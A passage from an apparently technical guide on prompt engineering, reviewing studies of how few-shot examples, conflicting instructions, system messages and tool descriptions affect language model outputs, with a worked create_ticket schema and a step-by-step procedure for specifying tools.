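When the examples contained wrong answers, GPT-4's score fell by almost 10 points under the original instruction but did not fall under the more detailed one. GPT-4 apparently took little from the answers in the examples once the instruction described the format. GPT-3.5 still lost 2.3 points under the detailed instruction and Llama 2-Chat lost 5.2, so these weaker models continued to rely on the answers.

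### Stronger models and reasoning models

Cheng and colleagues tested whether worked solutions still help more capable tuned models solve mathematics problems. Their main tests covered Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 with up to 70 billion, Gemma 2 and Ministral-8B. These models date from 2024, so they are well behind today's best. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step.

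The researchers tested seven methods of selecting eight solved problems from the training data for each prompt. One picked the problems most similar to the new one, another picked those with the longest solutions, and another picked at random. On both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems, adding these examples left most models' scores about the same or slightly lower. Using fewer examples didn't change the conclusion. A few combinations beat the prompt without examples on GSM8K, but only by about 0.2 points.

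The examples might have been too simple for these models, so the team also tried solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These worked better than the traditional examples, and in a few cases slightly better than no examples. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, scored slightly higher on MATH with six of Qwen2.5-Max's solutions than with none.

The researchers conclude that examples mainly show these models the expected answer format. Their best evidence comes from GSM8K scores under the old, faulty grading script. They replaced more and more of each example with "xxx". When only the phrase "So the answer is" remained, the examples still raised the score, although they contained no mathematics and so can hardly have improved the model's reasoning. Removing that phrase too returned the score to its level without examples.

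They also claim that strong models largely ignore the content of examples, because replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference to accuracy. But adding eight examples changed which GSM8K problems Llama 3.1 8B solved, so the examples affected its answers even though they didn't improve its average accuracy.

There is less evidence on reasoning models. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 says that few-shot prompting consistently lowered the model's performance, but gives no figures. It recommends describing the problem and the output format directly. One possible reason for the drop is that a short worked solution leads the model to write a shorter chain of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues suspected something similar in Ministral-8B, which isn't a reasoning model but seemed to imitate the simplified reasoning in its examples. Researchers could test this explanation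 by comparing the length of a reasoning model's traces with and without examples, and checking whether the extra errors occur in the shorter traces.

The number of examples can matter too. *The Few-shot Dilemma*, a 2025 study, gave models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 more and more examples of how to classify software requirements. Some models improved at first and then got worse, and the best number of examples differed between models. Developers therefore have to find the best number by testing, and test again when they switch models.

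### Examples that cover only part of the task

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, examples helped even when their labels were random, because the models could already do the tasks. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) studied a model that couldn't do the task. They tested the tuned, one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on questions about compass directions. In one question, someone walks south along the east shore of a lake, and the model has to work out which direction the lake is in (west). In another, the person walks along the east shore of an island, and the model has to work out which direction the sea is in (east).

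The two questions have nearly the same wording, but the rule is reversed. The lake lies opposite the named shore, and the sea lies on the same side. The full test had 5,760 questions in six templates, and guessing among eight directions would score 12.5%. The researchers ran 11 set-ups, each limiting the examples and test questions in a different way. The table shows four.

| Source of the examples | No examples | 16 examples | 400 examples |
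|---|---|---|---|
| All six templates | 4.38% | 11.43% | 20.00% |
| One lake template, tested on the other five | 7.35% | 3.75% | 12.79% |
| All templates, with equal shares of each direction | 6.94% | 5.73% | 21.44% |
| All templates, but no questions with "She is" | 7.40% | 2.60% | 9.79% |

Sixteen examples helped in seven of the 11 set-ups and hurt in the other four, and the model did worse than guessing every time. Andreakis and colleagues say the fall from 7.35% to 3.75% happened because the model learned the lake rule and applied it where it was wrong.

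Their own results contradict this explanation. The lake rule gives the right answer for three of the five other templates, so a model that applied it consistently would score about 60%, not 3.75%. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the lake questions, it did apply the rule consistently and scored 58.73%, with nearly perfect results on those three templates and 0% on the two about islands.

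The model more likely failed to learn any rule from the 16 examples. Without examples, about 72% of its wrong answers repeated a direction from the question. With 400 examples of the lake template, it answered "south" to 3,380 of the 4,800 questions, although each direction was the answer to 50 examples. Accuracy also fell in two set-ups where the examples came from every template, so covering the whole task didn't prevent the harm. The choice of the 16 examples may also have mattered, but the study doesn't report how much the results varied between random sets.

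These results show that examples can make a weak model worse, but they don't show why. The fine-tuned model did learn the rule it was shown, and as a result it got every island question wrong. A prompt whose examples all follow one rule could mislead a capable model in the same way, unless the instruction mentions the exception.

### When examples contradict the instruction

Conflicts often arise by accident. Suppose a developer changes the date format in an instruction but leaves the old examples in place:

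```
Write dates as YYYY-MM-DD.

Order 118: shipped 05 Mar 2026
Order 119: shipped 11 Mar 2026
Order 120:
```

Suppose a prompt's instruction asks for a new format but its examples use an old one. If the model treats both as evidence of which format is wanted, the result depends on how strong each is. For instance, if the instruction favours the new format by 50 to 1 and each example favours the old one by 10 to 1, one example leaves the odds at 5 to 1 for the new format, and two shift them to 2 to 1 for the old one. The figures are invented, and real models don't follow Bayes' rule closely, but the calculation shows how a few outdated examples could outweigh a clear instruction.

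No large study has tested this kind of conflict directly in current models. The closest evidence comes from three experiments with older ones.

#### The wrong definition with the right examples

In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tuned T5 models on more than 1,400 tasks. For each new task, they replaced the definition with that of another task chosen at random, and gave the models either no examples or two correct ones. These are the accuracies of the 3-billion-parameter model on the six kinds of task that required an exact answer.

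| Kind of task | Right definition, no examples | Right definition, examples | Wrong definition, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a question has an answer | 49.8% | 63.6% | 53.3% |
| Cause and effect | 50.0% | 48.2% | 45.9% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 36.1% | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| Purpose of a line of dialogue | 43.2% | 57.0% | 33.8% |
| Word analogies | 19.7% | 51.8% | 38.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 40.1% | 46.6% | 28.3% |

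In this table, examples with a wrong definition worked better than the right definition alone on only three of the six kinds of task, though Gu and colleagues report that this was mostly the case. The examples still had a large effect, since the model scored only about 1% to 3% on most of these tasks when it had a wrong definition and no examples.

Models still use the definition when they have examples, although later accounts of this result sometimes claim otherwise. When the prompt had examples, changing to a wrong definition lowered this model's score by 2 to 23 points. The 11-billion-parameter version lost 8 to 25 points on the same kinds of task, but less than 2 on correcting grammar, probably because two pairs of faulty and corrected sentences make the task obvious.

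A random definition is easy for examples to override because it often doesn't fit the input at all. For instance, the definition may be to answer a question when the input is a sentence with a grammatical mistake.

#### An instruction with swapped labels

Srivastava and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to label favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", but gave it examples with the ordinary labels. They made similar changes for the other classification tasks. Accuracy against the ordinary labels fell, so the instruction affected the answers even though every example contradicted it.

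The examples had two advantages over the instruction. The prompt directed the model to use them to understand the task, and they used the labels with their ordinary meaning. An instruction that had an effect despite these advantages might have a larger one without them. But the paper shows the results only in a chart and doesn't report how often the model followed the instruction and how often it was just confused.

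#### An earlier reply as an example

Earlier requests and replies in a conversation can act as examples, even if nobody wrote them for that purpose. They show the model how the conversation has gone so far, as the record of past actions does for an agent. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when an earlier reply breaks a rule in the system message, the text that a developer places before the user's messages.

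In this test, the system message set a format for all replies. The researchers wrote a first exchange between the user and the model, added a second request, and checked whether the model's next reply followed the format. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and the average of six models, all from 2024.

| Conversation | Average | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exchange follows the system message | 79.6 | 86.8 | 69.5 |
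| First reply breaks the format | 68.9 | 78.1 | 57.2 |
| First request also asks for a conflicting format | 59.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 |
| Second request asks for a conflicting format too | 17.7 | 28.6 | 6.3 |
| Format rule moved to the second request, first exchange conflicts | 84.2 | 86.6 | 84.7 |

One reply in the wrong format lowered the average by about 11 points, although the system message still stated the rule. This is the clearest measurement here of an example making a model follow an instruction less well. A new, conflicting request from the user had a much larger effect, lowering the average by a further 42 points.

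When the rule appeared in the latest request, the conflicting first exchange made almost no difference. The models scored 84.2, compared with 85.9 when everything was in a single message. Repeating an important rule next to the new request may keep bad examples earlier in the conversation from overriding it. The researchers suggest that tuning teaches models to follow a user's most recent instruction, because users often change their minds.

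In the same study, models were more likely to follow an instruction when it was strictly worded. In text generation tasks, the average score was 50.6 when the system message was strict and the conflicting request was mild, but 10.4 when the system message was mild and the request was strict. Adding a general rule that the system message always takes priority brought no noticeable improvement.

### What decides a conflict between two instructions

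A system message comes first in the conversation, has a special role in the chat format, and usually reads like a policy. Any of these could affect whether a model follows it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors by keeping the text of each instruction the same and changing only how it reached the model. In one scenario, the model was asked for the names in a data file, with one instruction requiring the style "userName" and another "user-name". No reply could satisfy both, so a program could check which instruction the model had followed.

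The study covered 1,080 scenarios and 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. Each Qwen model ran both with and without reasoning, which made 26 configurations. The percentages below exclude replies that followed neither instruction.

| Situation | How often the first instruction won |
|---|---|
| Both instructions in one message | 72% to 95% |
| Instructions in separate messages | 23% to 63% |
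| System message against a later message, Qwen 3 | 6% to 17% |
| System message against a later message, Qwen 3.5 | 12% to 42% |
| System message against a later message, gpt-oss | 63% and 76% |

When both instructions were in a single message, the models usually followed the first one in every configuration. Splitting the instructions between two messages greatly reduced this advantage, and in 16 of the 26 configurations the models followed the later message more often. The Qwen models usually followed a later message over the system message. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to give the system message priority, which may explain why it did better. Of all valid replies, including those that followed neither instruction, 35% from the smaller gpt-oss model and 51% from the larger one obeyed the system message.

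The system role sometimes made an instruction weaker. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models in a conflict followed a policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same text, labelled as a policy, was at the start of a user message. The difference appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 points. The chat formats put tool descriptions in the same place as the system message, so those descriptions may be responsible rather than the role itself. In formatting tasks, which had no tools, the system role never had this effect.

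The position of the request also mattered. The Qwen 3 models followed the later of two conflicting instructions 17 to 29 points more often when that instruction came after the request than when both came before it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an instruction placed after the request as a correction.

Reasoning helped the larger Qwen models when the prompt gave each instruction a numbered priority. The largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the stated order in 95% of cases with reasoning on and 76% with it off. But at most 2.9% of replies in any configuration flagged the conflict or hedged, so a user would rarely learn that the model had dropped an instruction.

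All the conflicts in this study were between instructions, so the results apply to examples only by analogy. In a typical prompt, the examples and the instruction are in the same message. If the advantage of coming first applies to examples too, an instruction above the examples should be followed more often than one below them. But the examples would then be closer to the new input, and they may repeat the wrong pattern several times. A direct test would put the same rule before and after one, three and eight contradictory examples, and count how often the output follows the rule.

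### How developers' advice has changed

Anthropic's 2024 prompting guide recommended three to five examples and said that more examples improved performance, especially on complex tasks. Its current advice emphasises relevance and diversity, so that examples resemble the real inputs but differ enough from one another that the model doesn't pick up an unintended pattern. This fits the evidence better than a general preference for more examples, since some models tested in *The Few-shot Dilemma* got worse as the number of examples grew.

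OpenAI's 2025 guide to its reasoning models advises developers to try a prompt without examples first and add some only if the output has complex requirements. It also says that examples should match the instructions closely, because differences between them can lead to poor results. The advice to start without examples agrees with DeepSeek's recommendation for R1 and with Cheng and colleagues' findings for tuned models in mathematics.

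OpenAI's guide for GPT-4.1 advises developers to state in the rules any important behaviour that the examples show. This guards against the model misinterpreting an example, and it makes contradictions easier to notice. The guide also reports that, when instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the one nearer the end of the prompt. Laddha and colleagues found that all 14 models they tested tended to follow the earlier instruction when the conflict was within a single message. Their instructions were mostly one line long and they didn't test GPT-4.1, so both observations may be correct. A developer who can't remove a conflict would need to test both orders on their own model.

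## How to specify tools: descriptions, schemas and sample calls

A tool is a function that a language model can ask a program to run, such as a web search or a command that adds an entry to a company's ticket system. The developer can specify the tool in the prompt with a description, a formal list of parameters, sample calls or a mix of these. Errors matter more here than in most written answers because a program acts on the output. One wrong value can make the call fail or, worse, make it run for the wrong customer.

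### From definition to result

A tool definition contains a name, a plain-text description and a parameter schema, which lists each parameter and its type. Developers usually write the schema in JSON Schema, a standard notation for structured data. Suppose a developer defines a `create_ticket` tool and a user writes, "The login page is down. Please file a ticket." Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* (2024) and the company's current documentation, *Define tools*, explain what happens next.

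1. The developer's program sends the user's message and the tool definitions to the model's provider.
2. The provider's software turns the definitions into text and places them in the prompt, ahead of the developer's own system message.
3. The model generates either an ordinary reply or a call, which consists of a tool name and a set of parameter values.
4. The developer's program reads the call and runs the function.
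5. The program adds the result or an error message to the conversation, and the model then writes a reply or makes another call.

A tool definition affects the output in the same way as the rest of the prompt. The model receives only the definition, the conversation and the results of earlier calls, never the function's code.

| Part of the definition | What it can express | What it can't express |
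|---|---|---|
| Name | The general purpose of the tool | Details of its use |
| Description | When to call the tool, what it returns, its limits, and rules that link parameters | Very little, though the text may be vague or wrong |
| Type | Whether a value is text, a number, a list or a group of fields | Which texts or numbers make sense |
| Enumeration | The full list of permitted values | When to use each value, unless the names make it obvious |
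| Input example | A complete set of values in the right format | The request that led to them, and which of their features matter |

An input example is a sample tool call placed inside the tool's definition. Most examples in prompts pair an input with an output, but this kind contains only the output, which is the finished call, without the user message that came before it.

### What the create_ticket schema leaves open

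The `create_ticket` tool comes from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the November 2025 announcement of input examples. In shortened form, its schema is:

```
title        text (required)
priority     low, medium, high or critical
labels       list of texts
reporter     id, name, contact (email, phone)
due_date     text
escalation   level (whole number), notify_manager (true or false),
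             sla_hours (whole number)
```

The enumeration for priority rules out "urgent", but most of the other fields allow far more than the ticket system can probably handle. Anthropic points out that `due_date` accepts "2024-11-06", "Nov 6, 2024" and a full timestamp. The reporter's ID could be a long random identifier, "USR-12345" or just "12345". The schema also doesn't specify when to include contact details, or how the escalation level and the promised response time in hours (`sla_hours`) relate to the priority.

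These conventions are specific to one company's software, so general knowledge won't supply them, and the model has to guess any that the tool definition leaves out. For translating French or naming capitals, by contrast, a prompt only has to indicate which existing ability to use.

### What three sample calls settle

Anthropic's solution was to add three input examples to the definition.

| Field | Login failure | Dark mode request | Documentation update |
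|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Login page returns 500 error | Add dark mode support | Update API documentation |
| Priority | critical | – | – |
| Labels | bug, authentication, production | feature-request, ui | – |
| Reporter | Jane Smith, USR-12345 | Alex Chen, USR-67890 | – |
| Contact | Email and phone | – | – |
| Due date | 2024-11-06 | – | – |
| Escalation | Level 2, notify manager, 4 hours | – | – |

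The examples show clearly that IDs consist of "USR-" and five digits, and that labels are in lower case with hyphens. One date is nearly enough to fix the date format, but a day above 12 would have made the order of day and month certain. The documentation ticket shows that a title alone is acceptable.

The sample calls are much weaker evidence about when to fill in the optional fields. According to Anthropic, Claude learns from them that critical bugs need contact details and an escalation, that feature requests need only a reporter, and that internal tasks need only a title. But the login ticket is the only one with an escalation, a priority, a bug label, a due date or contact details, so any of the other four could be the reason for the escalation. A model might escalate every critical ticket, or every bug, and notify a manager each time. It might also leave the priority off every feature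 request.

The model may also copy values from an example into a real call. If a user writes that "Jane" has reported a fault but gives no ID, and an example in the prompt contains a Jane with the ID USR-12345, the model may use that ID. The call fits the schema, so the program may file the ticket under the wrong person without reporting an error. Anthropic advises developers to use realistic data in examples rather than fillers such as "string". An ID in the right format that the system always rejects, such as USR-00000, would show the format and still make copying easy to detect.

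In Anthropic's internal tests, input examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%, but Anthropic doesn't describe the tests or state whether the tools already had good descriptions. The printed version of `create_ticket` has no description, so it shows how examples improve on a bare schema. A few sentences of description might have prevented many of the same errors.

### The same tool with a fuller definition

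Here is a version of the tool without examples. The company's rules and the two other tools it mentions are invented.

```json
{
  "name": "create_ticket",
  "description": "Creates a new support ticket and returns its ID. Use it when the user reports a fault or asks for a change. To edit an existing ticket, use update_ticket. The system looks up the reporter's contact details and sets the response time from the priority. Leave out any optional field that the request doesn't settle.",
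  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The problem or request in under ten words"
      },
      "priority": {
        "enum": ["low", "medium", "high", "critical"],
        "description": "critical: customers can't use the product. high: a main feature fails. Otherwise medium or low"
      },
      "labels": {
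        "type": "array",
        "items": {"enum": ["bug", "feature-request", "authentication", "ui", "docs"]}
      },
      "reporter_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^USR-[0-9]{5}$",
        "description": "Get this from find_user. Never guess it"
      },
      "due_date": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$",
        "description": "YYYY-MM-DD. Only if the user gives a deadline"
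      },
      "escalate_to": {
        "enum": ["on_call_engineer", "manager"],
        "description": "Only if the user asks for escalation, whatever the priority"
      }
    },
    "required": ["title", "priority"]
  }
}
```

| Question | Original schema | Schema with three examples | Fuller definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to write a date | Open | Shown once | Stated, and a program can check it |
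| Form of a reporter's ID | Open | Shown twice | Stated, and a program can check it |
| Where to find the ID | Open | Open | Stated |
| Which labels exist | Open | Five shown, others possible | Complete list |
| When to add contact details | Open | Shown once | The model no longer decides |
| How response time relates to priority | Open | One pair of values | The model no longer decides |
| When to escalate | Open | Shown once, with several possible reasons | Stated |
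| Example values that a model could copy | None | Names, IDs, an email address, a phone number, a date | None |

Much of the improvement comes from asking the model to fill in six values instead of eleven. The ticket system presumably stores each person's email address, so it can look that up more reliably than a model can. A developer who doesn't control the ticket system can write a small function that accepts the six values and fills in the rest. The new version also removes nested fields, in line with Anthropic's 2024 advice to simplify a schema when Claude has trouble with it.

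The new definition still has gaps. The pattern would reject "12345" but accept a correctly formatted ID that belongs to nobody. "Under ten words" is a rough guide to a good title, and two or three real titles would show the preferred style better. Nobody has tested the new definition against Anthropic's, so this comparison is based only on reading them.

### Documentation and examples in experiments

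In 2023, researchers usually taught models to use tools by showing them examples. In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (2023), Hsieh, Chen and colleagues tested whether documentation could replace those examples. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on three existing benchmarks with and without documentation, and varied the number of examples. On mathematics problems with tables, the model did about as well with documentation and no examples as it did with 16 examples. On questions about pairs of images, it did about as well as it did with 12. Without documentation, accuracy fell sharply as they removed examples.

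These benchmarks had at most 20 tools, so Hsieh and colleagues also built a test with 200. They took commands from Google's cloud platform and renamed them so that no model could have seen them in training. Each of the 50 questions required at least two commands. The table gives F1 scores.

| Prompt | text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documentation nor examples | 0.02 | 0.13 |
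| Best result with examples only | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Documentation only | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Documentation and examples | 0.35 on average | 0.42 to 0.44 |

A few examples can't cover 200 commands, which explains most of the difference. In one case, the examples often showed how to copy data but didn't include the option for choosing a port. The model used `-P`, which works in a similar Linux command, while the documentation gave the correct `--port`. This is strong evidence that examples don't scale to large sets of tools, but weaker evidence about a single tool with awkward parameters, where three examples could cover most cases. Scores rose with longer documentation up to about 600 words and then fell, though current models handle long texts much better.

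#### Learning a tool from its calls alone

Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025), in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, studied tools with missing or outdated documentation. They collected calls from agents that had used the original documentation successfully. Each sample included the user's task and the earlier steps as well as the call. The researchers then gave new agents one of four kinds of information:

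- the samples themselves
- documentation that a model had written from the samples
- this generated documentation with the bare calls added at the end
- the original documentation

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with five samples per function. τ-Bench simulates customer service for a shop, CRMArena covers managing customer records, and WorkBench covers office tasks such as email.

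| Benchmark and model | Samples | Generated documentation | Generated documentation and calls | Original documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, o3-mini | 48.5 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 78.6 |
| τ-Bench, GPT-4o | 54.6 | 27.7 | 58.2 | 86.3 |
| CRMArena, o3-mini | 69.2 | 52.3 | 60.5 | 72.1 |
| CRMArena, GPT-4o | 66.3 | 8.2 | 54.1 | 84.5 |
| WorkBench, o3-mini | 41.5 | 28.9 | 32.6 | 24.2 |
| WorkBench, GPT-4o | 17.8 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 17.3 |

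The original documentation was best on τ-Bench and CRMArena, but on WorkBench, o3-mini did much better with the samples. Patel and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the test tasks closely resembled those in the samples. The samples also showed which calls came earlier, information that a description of a single function may omit. For example, an agent has to search for an email before replying to it.

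Generated documentation was worse than the samples in all six rows, so the model that wrote it must have lost or distorted information. Some of it described parameters that didn't exist. On τ-Bench, order numbers must begin with "#", but none of the generated documentation mentioned this. The error message was only "Order not found", which gave an agent no reason to suspect the format. In two of three trials, a model that wrote guidelines after practising with the tools advised removing the "#". When the researchers added a sentence stating the rule, with one valid and one invalid order number, success rose from 10% to 49%. Stating one convention can therefore make a large difference, but this result doesn't show whether the rule or the examples helped, since the added sentence contained both.

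The study also found signs that models pick up accidental patterns from sample calls, as they might with `create_ticket`. Documentation written from more samples was more likely to list two optional time parameters as required, probably because the calls repeatedly included them. On WorkBench and CRMArena, agents given the list of bare calls tended to call the same function repeatedly. Agents given 25 or more raw samples per function scored zero on τ-Bench and CRMArena, but this was because the prompts no longer fitted in the models' context windows.

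#### Improving a description from what the tool does

A developer can also run the tool and correct its description. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, tested ToolObserver, which automates this. An agent attempts a task with the current descriptions. A second model then reads the record of calls and results and rewrites the descriptions, and the process repeats.

In the simplest of three environments, the researchers gave ordinary functions meaningless names and removed their documentation. GPT-5 reached 80% accuracy with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tries out each tool separately before the task begins. In another condition, the functions had descriptions but no information about their parameters. The agents kept calling them with no values and scored zero. ToolObserver raised the score to 86%, close to the 95% that agents achieved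 with complete documentation.

The other environments used tools whose behaviour is harder to describe. In chess, GPT-5 chose between several chess programs at each turn, and in web research it chose between search engines that covered different subjects. In these environments, the rewriting model also received feedback on whether the agent had succeeded.

| Task for GPT-5 | Measure | Minimal descriptions | After ToolObserver | Complete descriptions |
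|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs for different phases of the game | Best program chosen | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess programs of different strengths | Best program chosen | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Search engines for different subjects | Correct answers | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| The same, plus a general search engine | Correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

The last row recovers 0.3 of a possible 6 points, or 5% of the gap, which Hallinan and colleagues describe as a significant part. ToolObserver worked best when the agent could quickly see its mistake from a failed call. When the chess programs differed only in strength, a single move revealed little, but one accurate sentence about each program would have solved the problem completely. A developer who knows such a fact can write it down with far less effort than an agent would need to discover it.

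*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) trains a model to improve the descriptions of tools it hasn't seen, without running the tools or changing their schemas.

### Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

Many developers now use tools whose descriptions someone else wrote. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, introduced by Anthropic, for connecting models to tools. An MCP server publishes tools, and the program running the model fetches their names, descriptions and schemas and puts them in the prompt.

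These definitions are often poor. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with the code behind them on 10,831 servers. They counted 3,449 cases in which a description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter, 3,093 in which it didn't say what the tool returns, and 7,894 in which the tool's name also appeared elsewhere.

They then varied the descriptions of ten servers and sent each server 100 requests. GPT-4o mini selected a tool 17.8% of the time when the description clearly stated what the tool does and when to use it, compared with 6.2% when that statement was poor. Accurate descriptions raised the selection rate by 8.8 points and complete ones by 5.9. When five servers did the same job, the one with the best description received 72% of the calls. These figures measure how often a small, older model chose a tool, and a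 well-written description could increase calls to a bad tool just as easily. Hallinan and colleagues saw a similar effect in chess, where the agent always picked the second-best program because the best one had a vaguer description.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, studied whether better descriptions lead to better results. Three language models graded the descriptions of 856 tools on six features, including purpose, limitations, parameters and examples. At least one feature was inadequate in 97.1% of the descriptions, but this includes descriptions that only failed to mention limitations. The more serious problem is that 56% didn't clearly explain the tool's purpose.

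Hasan and colleagues had a model expand tool descriptions to cover every feature, then tested agents on a benchmark of realistic tasks. The median success rate rose by 5.85 points, but the agents took 67% more steps, and performance fell in about one case in six. Shorter descriptions that kept only some features often worked as well. Removing the examples caused no statistically significant loss in any model or subject area tested. This is the most direct evidence on tool examples from outside the companies that sell the models. However, a model wrote these examples to fill gaps in the descriptions, whereas a developer would choose input examples to correct known errors.

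The same study illustrates how a small change of wording can replace an example. The instructions for a tool that retrieved historical share prices were to give either a `period` or a start and end, but the tool didn't define parameters for the start and end. When asked about events "around last March", the model requested several years of prices. With another version of the tool, which had parameters called `start_date` and `end_date`, each with the format yyyy-mm-dd, the model requested only the dates it needed.

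### How developers' advice has changed

Anthropic's 2024 documentation told developers to complete a tool's description before adding examples. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a separate field for examples and recommended one to five per tool. It still suggested them only where the schema didn't make correct use obvious, as with nested fields, many optional parameters or local conventions. It advised against them for simple tools and for standard formats such as web addresses.

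In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), Thariq Shihipar advises developers to design better interfaces instead of giving examples. Shihipar writes that examples confine the newest models to a certain range of approaches, and instead describes a to-do list tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tool's status parameter can be `pending`, `in_progress` or `completed`, and these names alone suggest how to use it. A separate instruction tells the model to keep one item in progress.

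The post doesn't measure the effect of examples. It reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The removed text included strict rules and repeated instructions, and some of the material moved to files that the model can open when needed, so the result doesn't show what happens when a developer removes only a tool's examples.

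The post also says that giving examples used to be the "number one rule" for tools, which doesn't match the 2024 documentation. It still recommends code, test suites and mockups as references for Claude, and says that an HTML mockup of a design usually works better than a description. This is compatible with its advice on tool examples, because a user who supplies a mockup wants the output to resemble it closely, whereas a sample call is one of many possible calls, and most of its values should change.

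In its documentation as of November 2026, Anthropic is closer to its earlier advice. It calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor" in how well tools work and recommends at least three or four sentences per tool. It suggests considering input examples for complex tools, and its sample code for them uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models. The two pages therefore give different advice for the same generation of models. One possible reason is that Claude Code's tools do familiar things such as editing files, while a private ticket system has conventions that even the best model can't follow unless the developer supplies them.

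Examples also take up space in the prompt. Anthropic estimates that a simple input example takes 20 to 50 tokens and a complex one 100 to 200. The 2025 announcement describes a typical set of five MCP servers with 58 tools, whose definitions use about 55,000 tokens. Three complex examples for each tool would add 17,000 to 35,000. For large collections, Anthropic lets the model search for tools and load only the definitions it needs. The search uses names and descriptions, so it may miss a tool with a vague description.

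OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-4.1 instead tells developers to put examples in a separate section of the system prompt and keep the tool's description thorough but fairly short. An example in the system prompt can include the user's request, so it can show when to call a tool and when to ask a question first. Anthropic's field can't do this, but its software rejects any input example that doesn't fit the schema, which catches outdated examples. Neither company has published a comparison of the two placements.

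OpenAI also warns that a model told to call a tool before every reply may invent values it lacks, and suggests telling the model to ask the user for them. OpenAI's advice to try reasoning models without examples first is a sensible default for tools as well.

### A procedure for specifying a tool

The studies and the companies' advice agree on enough to suggest an order of work.

1. **Write the description.** Cover what the tool does, when to use it and when not to, what it returns, and any rule that links its parameters. Check the text against the code, since a wrong description can do more harm than a short one.

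2. **Tighten the schema.** Replace free text with an enumeration wherever the list of values is short and stable. Put formats in the parameter descriptions, and remove any value that the program can look up or calculate. Make error messages specific too. "Order numbers must begin with #" would have told the agents in Patel and colleagues' study how to correct their calls.

3. **Test without examples.** Use real requests, including some that lack necessary information and some that don't need the tool. Sort the errors by type, because a wrong choice of tool usually calls for a better description, while a badly formatted date calls for a clearer parameter.

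4. **Add one to five varied examples for the errors that remain.** Suppose that the model still escalates every critical ticket, although the description forbids it. Two examples can break the link:

```json
[
  {"title": "Checkout fails for all customers", "priority": "critical"},
  {"title": "Add invoice export before audit", "priority": "medium",
   "escalate_to": "manager"}
]
```

The examples show that priority and escalation vary independently. The reason for escalating still has to be in the description, because an input example doesn't include the user's request.

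5. **Test for copied values.** Search the calls for every name, ID and date in the examples, using requests in which those values would be wrong. Anthropic's sample code for a weather tool shows what to avoid. It asks about San Francisco, and San Francisco is also the city in the first input example, so a copied value would look like a correct answer. Running the same requests with different examples gives the excess copy rate. Check optional fields as well, since a model can imitate when the examples fill them in without copying any value.

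6. **Repeat the tests when the model changes.** Include a run without the examples, because a newer model may no longer need them. With only 100 requests in each run, a rise from 90% to 95% could easily be due to chance.
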